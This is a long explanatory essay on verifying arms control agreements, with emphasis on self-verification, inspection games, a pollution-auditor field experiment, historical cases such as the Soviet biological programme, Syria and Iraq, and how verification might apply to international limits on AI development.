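# Arms control agreements verified by the party they constrain, and the limits of self-verification

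## Who can check that an arms control agreement is being kept?

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to limit, reduce or give up some kind of weapon or military activity. Each party gives up something it could have used for its own defence, so each wants to know whether the others are keeping their side. A panel of experts from sixteen governments described verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations (*Verification in all its aspects*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2008).

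The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, published *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook for officials and students, in 2003. According to the handbook, verification serves to detect breaches, deter them, and let parties that comply demonstrate it openly. The handbook warns that in rare cases a state that is cheating may go through the process to get a "clean bill of health".

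### From declaration to response

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither may hold more than 100 missiles of a certain type. Checking that they keep the agreement takes four steps.

The first is a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds. State A reports that it has 100 missiles, names the bases where they are kept and lists their serial numbers. Real treaties require similar declarations when they enter into force, with updates afterwards. A declaration cannot show that there is no 101st missile, but it commits A to details that others can check. If B later finds a missile at a base that A never listed, B has grounds for complaint without counting the rest.

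The next step is monitoring, which means collecting evidence before anyone decides what it means. B may photograph A's bases from orbit or send inspectors. Because a cap allows some missiles, seeing one does not prove a violation, which is why UNIDIR's handbook calls a complete ban almost always easier to verify than a limit. Tags make a limit easier to verify. Each permitted missile carries a unique tag that A cannot copy, and any missile without one is a violation, so inspectors can check a random sample instead of counting every missile. If A has mixed ten untagged missiles in with its 100 tagged ones, inspectors who examine 20 of the 110 at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. They have no chance of finding any if A keeps the ten in an undeclared shed and the inspectors visit only declared bases.

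Somebody then has to judge whether A has complied. Suppose B's satellite photographs show 104 missile-sized canisters at A's bases. Four of them may hold illegal missiles, contain training dummies, or be empty. The treaty may also leave it unclear whether a missile awaiting destruction still counts. Technical analysis narrows the possibilities, but UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024) notes that deciding whether another state has complied is often a political judgement, in which monitoring results are one factor among several.

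The last step is B's response. B can ask A for an explanation, request an inspection, take the matter to an international council, press for sanctions, or leave the treaty and build more missiles of its own. The government experts held that verification deters cheating only where the consequences are clear and assured. The usual test of a verification system is whether it has a reasonable chance of revealing a militarily significant breach early enough for the other side to act. Fifty missiles over the limit would probably be militarily significant, though one may not be.

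Verification in the strict sense consists of monitoring and judgement. It tests the declaration, while the response is political and not part of verification. Different parties can take different steps. A may write the declaration while B collects the evidence and a council of other states judges it. Most differences between treaties come from how negotiators divide this work.

### Missed violations and false accusations

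A checker can make two kinds of error. It can miss a violation by reporting compliance when A has 130 missiles, or make a false accusation by reporting a breach when A has exactly 100.

A missed violation harms B and any other state that kept to its limit because it believed A was doing the same. Those states have fewer missiles than they would have chosen had they known. A false accusation harms A, which faces sanctions or a damaged reputation for something it did not do. It can also harm B, if B abandons a treaty that was working and spends money on an unnecessary arms race.

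Accusers may also act in bad faith. Some treaties allow a party to demand a challenge inspection of a site where it suspects a breach, but the accuser may want only to embarrass its rival or to look at something unrelated to the treaty. Negotiators have guarded against this by making the accuser pay for an unjustified request. According to UNIDIR's handbook, as of 2003 states had seldom used challenge inspections and had not abused them.

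Discussions of treaties often cover only the chance of detecting a violation. In 1979 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which a method of checking earned "high confidence" if it would catch a violation at least 90 per cent of the time, and "very low" confidence if it would catch one less than 10 per cent of the time. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objected that no single number of this kind can describe a verification system. A checker that alleged a breach on any evidence, however weak, would never miss one and would score perfectly, but it would also accuse every innocent party, and the treaty would collapse. A proper description therefore needs two numbers, the probability of an accusation when the other side has cheated and the probability when it has not.

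With the same equipment, the fewer false accusations B makes, the more violations it will miss. If B accuses A as soon as it counts 101 canisters, it will sometimes do so over empty ones. If B waits until it counts 120, it will make fewer such mistakes, but A will be able to add some missiles without being accused. More or better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but B must still choose how much evidence is enough for an accusation.

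Two honest judges may also disagree about the same photographs. O'Neill's explanation is a standard rule of probability:

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of this evidence if A cheated ÷ probability of this evidence if A complied)

Suppose photographs are nine times as likely if A has cheated as if it has complied. An analyst who had put the chance of cheating at one in ten should now put it at one in two. An analyst who had started at one in two should now be at nine in ten, and might well recommend an accusation that the first would not. Both have reasoned correctly, but they reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs about A. This is one reason it matters who judges the evidence.

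O'Neill also concluded from the same arithmetic that better monitoring can leave B less certain that A has cheated when something suspicious turns up. If A knows that B can see more, A is less likely to cheat, so B has more reason to attribute an odd photograph to a fault in its own instruments. O'Neill judged a monitoring system by the breaches it deters and the false alarms it avoids. By that standard, a government that insists on unambiguous evidence may reject the better system.

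### The possible verifiers

A state that wants to check another without asking permission relies on what treaties call national technical means, which are its own satellites, aircraft, ground stations and other remote sensors, and the people who interpret what they collect. The term is also a euphemism for intelligence gathering in general, and negotiators have tended to leave it undefined. Several treaties, including the 1972 treaty on missile defences between the United States and the Soviet Union, protect this monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's instruments or conceal what the treaty limits. Satellites are poor at finding underground facilities or small activities inside large buildings, and only a few states own a full range of satellites.

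Satellites and inspectors can serve different masters. The table sets out five possible verifiers.

| Verifier | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it | Who checks the checker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bound party | Its own officials | Its own government | Nobody | Closest case: the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectorate |
| A rival | The rival's satellites, analysts or inspectors | The rival's government | Nobody, unless the rival accepts checks in return | One state's satellites watching another's bases |
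| Both parties, reciprocally | Each party, about the other | Each government, about the other | The other party, by the same rules | The American-Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles |
| A regional partner | Inspectors of a joint agency | The agency and the governments behind it | Those governments, and any international body that also inspects | The Argentine-Brazilian agency for nuclear materials |
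| An international body | The body's own inspectors and instruments | A council of member states, advised by the staff | Member states, through the council and their own monitoring | The International Atomic Energy Agency |

The rows are simpler than real treaties, which usually combine several of them. Almost every agreement starts from declarations by the bound parties, and states with good satellites keep using those satellites even where an international inspectorate exists.

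Under reciprocal verification, there is no higher authority over the two sides. American and Soviet negotiators set up joint commissions where each government could hear the other's complaints, but the commissions could act only if both governments agreed. If they did not, the complaining state had to decide for itself how to respond, and could go as far as leaving the treaty.

An international body can do more of the work, but not all of it. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, staff first try to resolve any anomaly with the state concerned. If they fail, the Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether there is a breach and reports it to the United Nations. According to the experts convened through the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the states that joined a treaty remain ultimately responsible for assessing compliance,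 even where such a body has a mandate to verify. These organisations also depend on their members for money and sometimes for intelligence, and relying on a single country's satellites may compromise their impartiality.

### When nobody checks the checker

Two arrangements leave the verifying party unchecked. Under self-verification, the party bound by the limit supplies and judges the evidence of its own compliance. Under one-sided verification, one party checks the others but is not checked itself. The problem is clearest when the unchecked party is the leader, meaning the state with the most advanced programme when the parties set the limit.

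Self-verification is easy to confuse with the ordinary practice of making declarations. UNIDIR's handbook distinguishes "passive" verification, which includes making declarations and hosting inspectors, from "active" verification, in which other states or an international organisation test what a party has reported. Self-verification has no active part. For example, a state declares 100 missiles, examines its own bases, and announces that its declaration was correct.

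One-sided verification involves active checking, but it still includes self-verification whenever the limit also binds the state doing the checking. Suppose that a leader, L, and two weaker states, M and N, all accept a limit of 100 missiles. Only L has satellites, and L sends inspectors to M and N but admits none. The evidence about M and N then comes from outside those states, but only L has the evidence to show whether L itself holds more than 100 missiles, so L is verifying its own compliance. Improving L's inspections of M and N would not change this.

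If the limit binds only M and N, L has made no promise that needs checking, and the arrangement is a cap that one state imposes on others. M and N still have no independent way to contest what L reports about them, and no assurance about what L is building.

Neither form of one-sided verification fits easily with the principles that the UN Disarmament Commission agreed in 1988, which UNIDIR's 2024 paper reprints. They give every party an equal right to take part in verification and call for verification without discrimination. The principles are non-binding guidelines for negotiators, but they match how states usually bargain. Each state wants to examine the others' affairs as closely as possible and finds that it must accept equal intrusion in return.

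### What a limit on AI could limit

Researchers have begun to ask whether states or companies could agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI) and verify them in similar ways. The answer depends first on what would be counted.

An agreement could cover chips, the specialised processors on which large AI models run, by limiting how many a party may own or where it may keep them. It could cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model, which engineers often write in FLOP. It could instead cap automated research, the share of the work of designing and testing new models that AI systems do themselves. Or it could restrict only deployment, meaning which finished models people may use, on what scale, and for what purposes.

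Chips are the nearest equivalent to missiles. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives three reasons for starting with computing hardware: it is physical and measurable, large projects concentrate it in big data centres, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. An inspector could in principle compare the declared number of chips with the number in the racks, much as in the missile example.

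Observing what the chips are doing is far harder. Moving a missile leaves an empty launcher, but trained models, data and algorithms can be copied to another building while the originals stay in place. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Somebody must therefore work out the amount of training compute from records or measuring devices. Automated research is even harder to observe, since it can use the same chips and much the same software as ordinary programming, and a party could describe it as such.

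How easily states can verify rules on AI deployment depends on where the model runs. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years, given serious effort and new equipment. They were much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

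Some of the difficulty would remain even if a developer let inspectors in. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that even the people who build advanced models find many of their properties hard to verify directly, because current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are inadequate. Several governments already require developers to report on their own systems, but the Board considers such reports no replacement for outside oversight. An outsider who doubts a report has less evidence to challenge it with than B had in its photographs of canisters.

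## Why does it matter what the checker stands to gain?

A verdict on compliance is informative only if the checker would have given a different one if the facts were different. A checker that gains by reporting compliance may report it whether or not the party complied, and other governments that know this will discount the report even when it is true. They have the same reason to discount an accusation from a checker that gains by reporting a breach.

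### What a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose a third state, C, has joined the treaty that limits A and B to 100 missiles each. C thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A is complying. Neutral inspectors visit A, and C knows from their record that they pass 95 per cent of parties that comply and 10 per cent of those that cheat.

If 1,000 states were in A's position, 600 would comply and 400 would cheat. The inspectors would pass 570 of the complying states and 40 of the cheats, so they would be right about 570 of the 610 states they passed. When C hears that A has passed, it should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that A is complying from 60 to about 93 per cent. The inspectors would fail the other 30 complying states and 360 cheats, so a failure should raise C's estimate of the chance that A is cheating from 40 to about 92 per cent.

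Suppose that A's own officials do the checking and always announce a pass. All 1,000 states pass but only 600 comply, so C's belief that A is complying stays at 60 per cent. Even if A's officials counted every missile with excellent instruments and told the truth, C would have heard the same announcement if A had cheated.

B has the opposite interest, because it wants A to be sanctioned. It accuses 90 per cent of cheats, as the neutral inspectors do, but it also accuses half of the states that comply. Only 360 of its 660 accusations are correct, so an accusation from B raises C's belief in a breach from 40 to about 55 per cent.

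| Checker | Passes a party that complies | Passes a party that cheats | C's belief in compliance after a pass | C's belief in a breach after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral inspectors | 95% | 10% | 93% | 92% |
| A's own officials | 100% | 100% | 60% | They never report a failure |
| B, a hostile rival | 50% | 10% | 88% | 55% |

A verifier with a stake in the outcome can still be persuasive when it reports against its own interest. If B clears A, C's estimate of the probability that A is complying rises to 88 per cent, because B would have preferred to accuse A.

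C may also be unsure how A's officials behave. Suppose C thinks there is a three in ten chance that they work exactly as the neutral inspectors would, and a seven in ten chance that they pass A regardless. A pass then raises C's belief in compliance from 60 to only about 67 per cent. If the officials announced a breach, however, C should believe them as firmly as it would the inspectors, since only honest officials would announce one. A state that really is complying therefore gains little from self-verification, because it does the work of checking but a pass barely raises C's confidence.

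*The Theory and the Technology of Verification* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that a state facing a possible enemy should want to be only "as confident as the true state of affairs justifies". By that standard, C would be wrong to take A's report as either reassurance or a sign of guilt.

### When a report costs nothing to make

Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that the sender can send without direct penalty, whether true or false, and that the receiver cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much such a message can convey when the sender knows something the receiver does not and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. The further apart the two parties' interests are, the fewer and wider the ranges become.

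Suppose there is no cap on missiles, A has between 0 and 100 of them, and B thinks every number in that range is equally likely. B will build as many missiles as it believes A has. If A were content for B to match its number, A could report that number and B could believe it.

But suppose A would like B to build ten fewer missiles than A has. If B believed exact figures, A would report 70 when it had 80. B would expect this and add ten to whatever A reported, so A would report 60 instead, and before long the figures would mean nothing. A cruder report can remain credible. Suppose A can report only "up to 70" or "more than 70", and B responds by building 35 or 85, the middle of each range. If A has 75 missiles, it would like B to build 65, which is nearer to 85 than to 35, so A does best by truthfully reporting "more than 70". If A has 65, it would like B to build 55, which is nearer to 35,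 so it does best by truthfully reporting "up to 70".

The dividing line falls at 50 + 2*d*, where *d* is how many fewer A wants B to build. When *d* is 1, A's report can distinguish as many as seven ranges. When *d* is 10, it can distinguish at most two, and when *d* is 25 or more, B can learn nothing from it.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes in how the interests of a sender and a receiver can relate. When both want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the messages are "babbling", and the receiver learns nothing about the truth from them. According to the notes, Schelling had already pointed out this contrast in 1960, and the cases in between prompted Crawford and Sobel's work.

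A report on compliance is a harder case than the missile count. In the missile example, A wanted B to build more when A itself had more, so their interests partly agreed. With compliance, A wants the others to believe it has complied whether or not it has, so they learn nothing from "we have complied" if A can lie without consequence. This is why the self-verifier in the table leaves C at 60 per cent.

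*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, as one end of a continuum. At the other end, a party can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A treaty declaration that lists bases and serial numbers falls somewhere between the two, because an inspector or a satellite may expose a false entry. Lying is risky only because somebody else might check, so a detailed declaration that no one is allowed to test is little better than cheap talk.

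In *Trust but Verify*, Abbott (1993) examined the major arms control treaties of the previous thirty years and distinguished assurance from verification. A party provides assurance when it gathers and shares information about itself, and carries out verification when it uses its own efforts to find out about the others. This is close to the UNIDIR handbook's distinction between passive and active verification. In Abbott's terms, self-verification consists entirely of assurance. Assurance is still useful to inspectors, because it can direct them to the right places and save them much of the counting.

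### How likely must detection be?

Chayes (2006) named reassurance and deterrence as the two functions of verification. The table and the missile example concern reassurance, meaning what other states can reasonably believe. Deterrence depends on what A expects to happen if it cheats.

Game theorists study deterrence with inspection games, in which an inspector checks a party that may gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and describe its later uses in auditing and other kinds of inspection. They treat inspection as an extension of a statistical test. Unlike nature in an ordinary test, the inspected party has a stake in the result and chooses its actions with the test in mind.

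The simplest version needs three quantities. Let *g* be what A gains from cheating that nobody detects, *L* what it loses if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. Complying brings A neither gain nor loss. The average result of cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

A does at least as well by complying when this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

*p* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*)

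If the penalty *L* is 4 and undetected cheating is worth *g* = 1 to A, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If *g* is 10, the chance must be at least 71 per cent. A larger penalty can make up for weaker detection, as long as there is some chance of detection. With *g* still at 10, raising *L* from 4 to 40 brings the required chance back down to 20 per cent.

Inspectors may not keep the chance of detection high enough to deter cheating. Suppose a visit costs them 1 and always catches a cheat, while a missed violation means a loss of 20. If they were certain that A would comply, they would save money by not visiting, and A would then cheat. If they were certain that A would cheat, they would always visit, and A would then comply. In equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The inspectors visit just often enough that A gains nothing on average by cheating, and A cheats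 5 per cent of the time, just often enough to make a visit worth its cost.

The inspectors can do better by announcing a rate of inspection in advance and committing to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership. If the announced chance of detection is slightly above the threshold, A has no reason to cheat. But the inspectors must then keep paying for visits where they expect to find nothing, so the announcement will persuade A only if A believes they will keep paying.

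Inspectors also have a limited number of visits, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a party that can count them. Once the inspectors have used their last visit, the party can cheat without being caught, so they must make the timing of their visits unpredictable. Suppose the party plans one violation in a twelve-month year, the penalty is four times the gain from a successful violation, and a visit in the month of the violation always uncovers it. Under von Stengel's formula, if the inspectors have one visit, the party can still expect to gain, on average, 69 per cent of what a successful violation would bring. With three visits, that falls to 22 per cent, and with six it is below 1 per cent.

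### When the inspected party sets the odds

All these calculations assume that someone other than A sets the probability of detection, *p*, but under self-verification A sets it. If A means to cheat, it will set *p* at zero and gain *g* without risk. A has no reason to avoid a high *p* if it means to comply, but other states cannot see which choice it has made.

A suffers the loss *L* only when other states learn of the breach, so good equipment does not solve this problem. Suppose A's auditors would find 95 per cent of breaches, but its government would publish only one finding in ten. The chance that other states learn of a breach is then 9.5 per cent, less than half of what deterrence requires even when cheating is worth only 1.

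A government does not completely control the odds that its violation will be exposed. One of its officials might leak a finding, or a foreign satellite might photograph the site. Either possibility could deter the government, but the deterrence would come from people it does not control.

A hostile checker weakens deterrence in a different way. In the simple game, A loses nothing by complying. If the checker accuses innocent parties with probability *a*, and a false accusation costs A the same *L* as a true one, complying now costs *a* × *L* on average. The condition becomes

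*p* ≥ (*g* + *a* × *L*) ÷ (*g* + *L*)

When *g* is 1 and *L* is 4, a checker that accuses 5 per cent of the innocent must catch 24 per cent of cheats to deter them, and one that accuses half of the innocent must catch 60 per cent. If the checker accuses everyone, A gains nothing by keeping its promise. The textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) notes that both players in an inspection game want to avoid false alarms. That is true of an inspector who is also harmed by a false alarm, but it need not be true of a rival that would welcome sanctions on A.

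Similar reasoning applies to limits on AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause development of the most advanced AI systems. In the main example, each country gets a value of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond. If the other finds out in time and resumes development, the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught in time is below about 32 per cent. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them.

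At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Deterrence works on a government that reasons as the model assumes, but offers little protection against one that miscalculates or values victory more highly.

Gan also assumes that any finding is truthful and public, which leaves out the checker's own interests. If the inspectorate published only half of its findings against one country, the two countries would have to pay for twice as much monitoring to deter that country. In Gan's example, that much monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating, so neither would sign.

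### Changing who pays the auditor

Theory predicts that a checker's report will depend on who hires and pays the checker. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested this with pollution auditors.

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996. Industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had to commission an audit every year from a certified private firm, which visited three times and sent its readings to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were apparently not taking all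 the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for two years at about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose these plants at random and left the rest under the old system.

In the new system the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received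 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

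The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the central pool paid them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest firms.

These results can be put in the same terms as the missile table. Under the old system about 56 per cent of readings truly complied, and an auditor's pass raised the chance that a reading complied to 66 per cent at most. Under the new system about 62 per cent complied, and a pass raised the chance to as much as 92 per cent. The auditors' passes went from almost worthless to nearly as informative as those of the imaginary neutral inspectors.

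The effect on pollution was more modest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Part of that difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit. In terms of the inspection game, more honest auditing raised *p* for every plant, but *L* was large only for the worst polluters.

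The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. The changes probably also depended on one another. A flat fee would do little if the plant could still choose a lenient auditor, as would random assignment if the fee did not cover the cost of measurement.

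### What does not carry over to states

The trial shows that the same people with the same instruments can file different reports when someone else pays them. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen between governments.

The regulator in Gujarat had authority over both the plants and the auditors. It could order a plant to accept an auditor the plant had not chosen, and could close the plant if the readings were bad. No one has that authority over a powerful state, which can refuse an inspector or leave the treaty. The loss *L* then depends on whether other states are willing to impose it.

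The engineers who repeated the readings had no stake in the results. Such people were easy to find with hundreds of local factories. Finding them would be harder in a dispute between two great powers, because most countries with the necessary expertise are allied to one side or trade heavily with both.

The auditors also knew where to measure. They reported on chimneys and waste pipes at registered plants, and another team could repeat the readings a few days later. The experiment tested whether auditors would report honestly on known sites, but not whether they could find a site that the owner had hidden, which is often the main worry in arms control.

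A regulator that oversees hundreds of plants can count an 80 per cent fall in false passes as a success. But a treaty may have only two important parties, and a single missed violation by one could leave the other unable to respond in time.

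## What happened when states vouched for their own disarmament?

Governments have several times promised to give up weapons and then themselves supplied most of the evidence that they had done so. Some were lying, while others had kept all or much of their promise but could not convince the people they most needed to convince.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Britain's draft had provided for on-site inspections. According to the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed both those provisions and a ban on research from the final text.

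A government that suspected a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From 1987 the parties exchanged yearly declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but no one was responsible for checking the declarations. Evidence that the Soviet Union was complying therefore came from Soviet officials, whose declarations did not mention an offensive programme.

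Leitenberg dates the Soviet Union's decision to expand its biological weapons programme to the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Raymond Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that the programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Very few Soviet officials knew of it, so a diplomat could have denied its existence in good faith.

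In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that they refused to let independent scientists investigate. Meat from infected animals can cause anthrax, and only Soviet doctors had the patients' records, so outsiders had little evidence to test the story against. Some American scientists found it plausible when Soviet experts presented it in the United States in 1988.

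Western governments had also put less effort into detecting violations. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets once the convention existed. Even after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

The truth began to come out in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow up to fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin, his successor in the Kremlin, admitted it in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force. An American team then mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in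 a narrow strip downwind of the military base.

Yeltsin's admission did not settle what had become of the programme. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to visits, but talks about access had failed by 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote. According to Zilinskas, senior officials under Vladimir Putin again described the Soviet work as purely defensive. A later government could retract the admission because there were no inspectors' findings on record.

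The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have created one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group had five negotiating days left in September 2026 to finish its proposals on verification and six other subjects for a conference in 2027. The United States has proposed using AI to verify compliance with the convention.

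### Warships heavier than their owners declared

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battle fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It capped displacement at 35,000 tons for battleships and 10,000 tons for cruisers. Under this treaty and its successors, governments told one another the displacement and main dimensions of their new ships, but they could not board each other's ships to check.

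Rivals could count battleships in harbour and estimate their length from a photograph. Weight was harder to judge, because it depended on the thickness of the armour and on machinery deep inside the hull. Several governments took advantage of this. Italy's Zara-class cruisers and some Japanese cruisers displaced more than 11,000 tons. Germany accepted the 35,000-ton limit in a 1937 agreement with Britain and gave that figure for the battleship *Bismarck*, which displaced more than 41,000 tons.

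The British learned about the Italian cruisers partly by luck. In 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged one of them, the *Gorizia*, which had been in service for about five years. She put into Gibraltar for repairs, where British dockyard staff could see that she was well over the limit. Proof of the *Bismarck*'s true weight came from German records after the war.

Governments that took the tonnage limit seriously ended up with weaker ships. The American cruiser *Pensacola* came out about 900 tons under the limit, weight that her designers could have used for armour. Other governments cheated on tonnage, which only a ship's owner could measure. But the limits on the number of battleships held until Japan openly left the treaty system at the end of 1936, largely because each navy could count its rivals' battleships for itself.

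### Syria's chemical declaration

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under an American-Russian plan and agreed to declare and give up its whole arsenal under inspection. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025).

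The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the convention, checked the items on the list thoroughly. All the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 have since been destroyed, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But the Syrian government had written the list and left things out.

Inspectors noticed gaps in Syria's declaration early on, and Syria corrected it, usually after they had found something. It had made 17 corrections by September 2021, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The other parties had suspended Syria's voting rights that April, hoping to encourage cooperation, but Bashar al-Assad's government became less cooperative.

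After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors access to sites, documents and former weapons experts. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) indicates how much the old declaration may have omitted. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the inspectors had information about more than 100 others. They had visited more than 20 of these and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. They had resolved seven of the 26 problems they had raised with the declaration since 2014.

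In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration, and in July it regained its voting rights. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs, as Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. In early November the inspectors found what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

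Thirteen years after Syria's original declaration of its chemical weapons, the case is still unresolved. The new government has difficulty proving what its predecessor did because Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, mines block the way to some sites, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo. Security threats also forced inspectors to leave the country for several weeks in the spring of 2026. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) quotes Russia's UN ambassador, whose government was Assad's ally, as having "reasonable doubts" about the inspectors' findings.

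### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. Economic sanctions would remain until it complied. Iraq declared only part of what it had. That summer its officials secretly destroyed much of the rest and kept few records.

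Iraq told the inspectors about some of this destruction in March 1992. Until July 1995, it denied having had an offensive biological programme. It gave a fuller account only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected that August.

The inspectors had to use the remains to work out what Iraq had destroyed. Missiles left engines and other identifiable parts, and the inspectors eventually accounted for 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. They could not confirm Iraq's claim that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and disposed of all of it in 1991. Soil tests at a dump can show that someone poured anthrax there, but not how much, and Iraq had no convincing records of either the production or the disposal.

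In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. By then the United States and Britain had gone to war over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

Iraq had lied repeatedly, and it destroyed the weapons in secret partly to hide how many it had failed to declare. Its lies and its missing records both damaged its credibility, and it is unclear from this case which did more harm. When Iraqi officials finally told the truth about the anthrax, they could not prove it.

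### The American renunciation of 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks. It did both fairly openly, and American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation through former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer research laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

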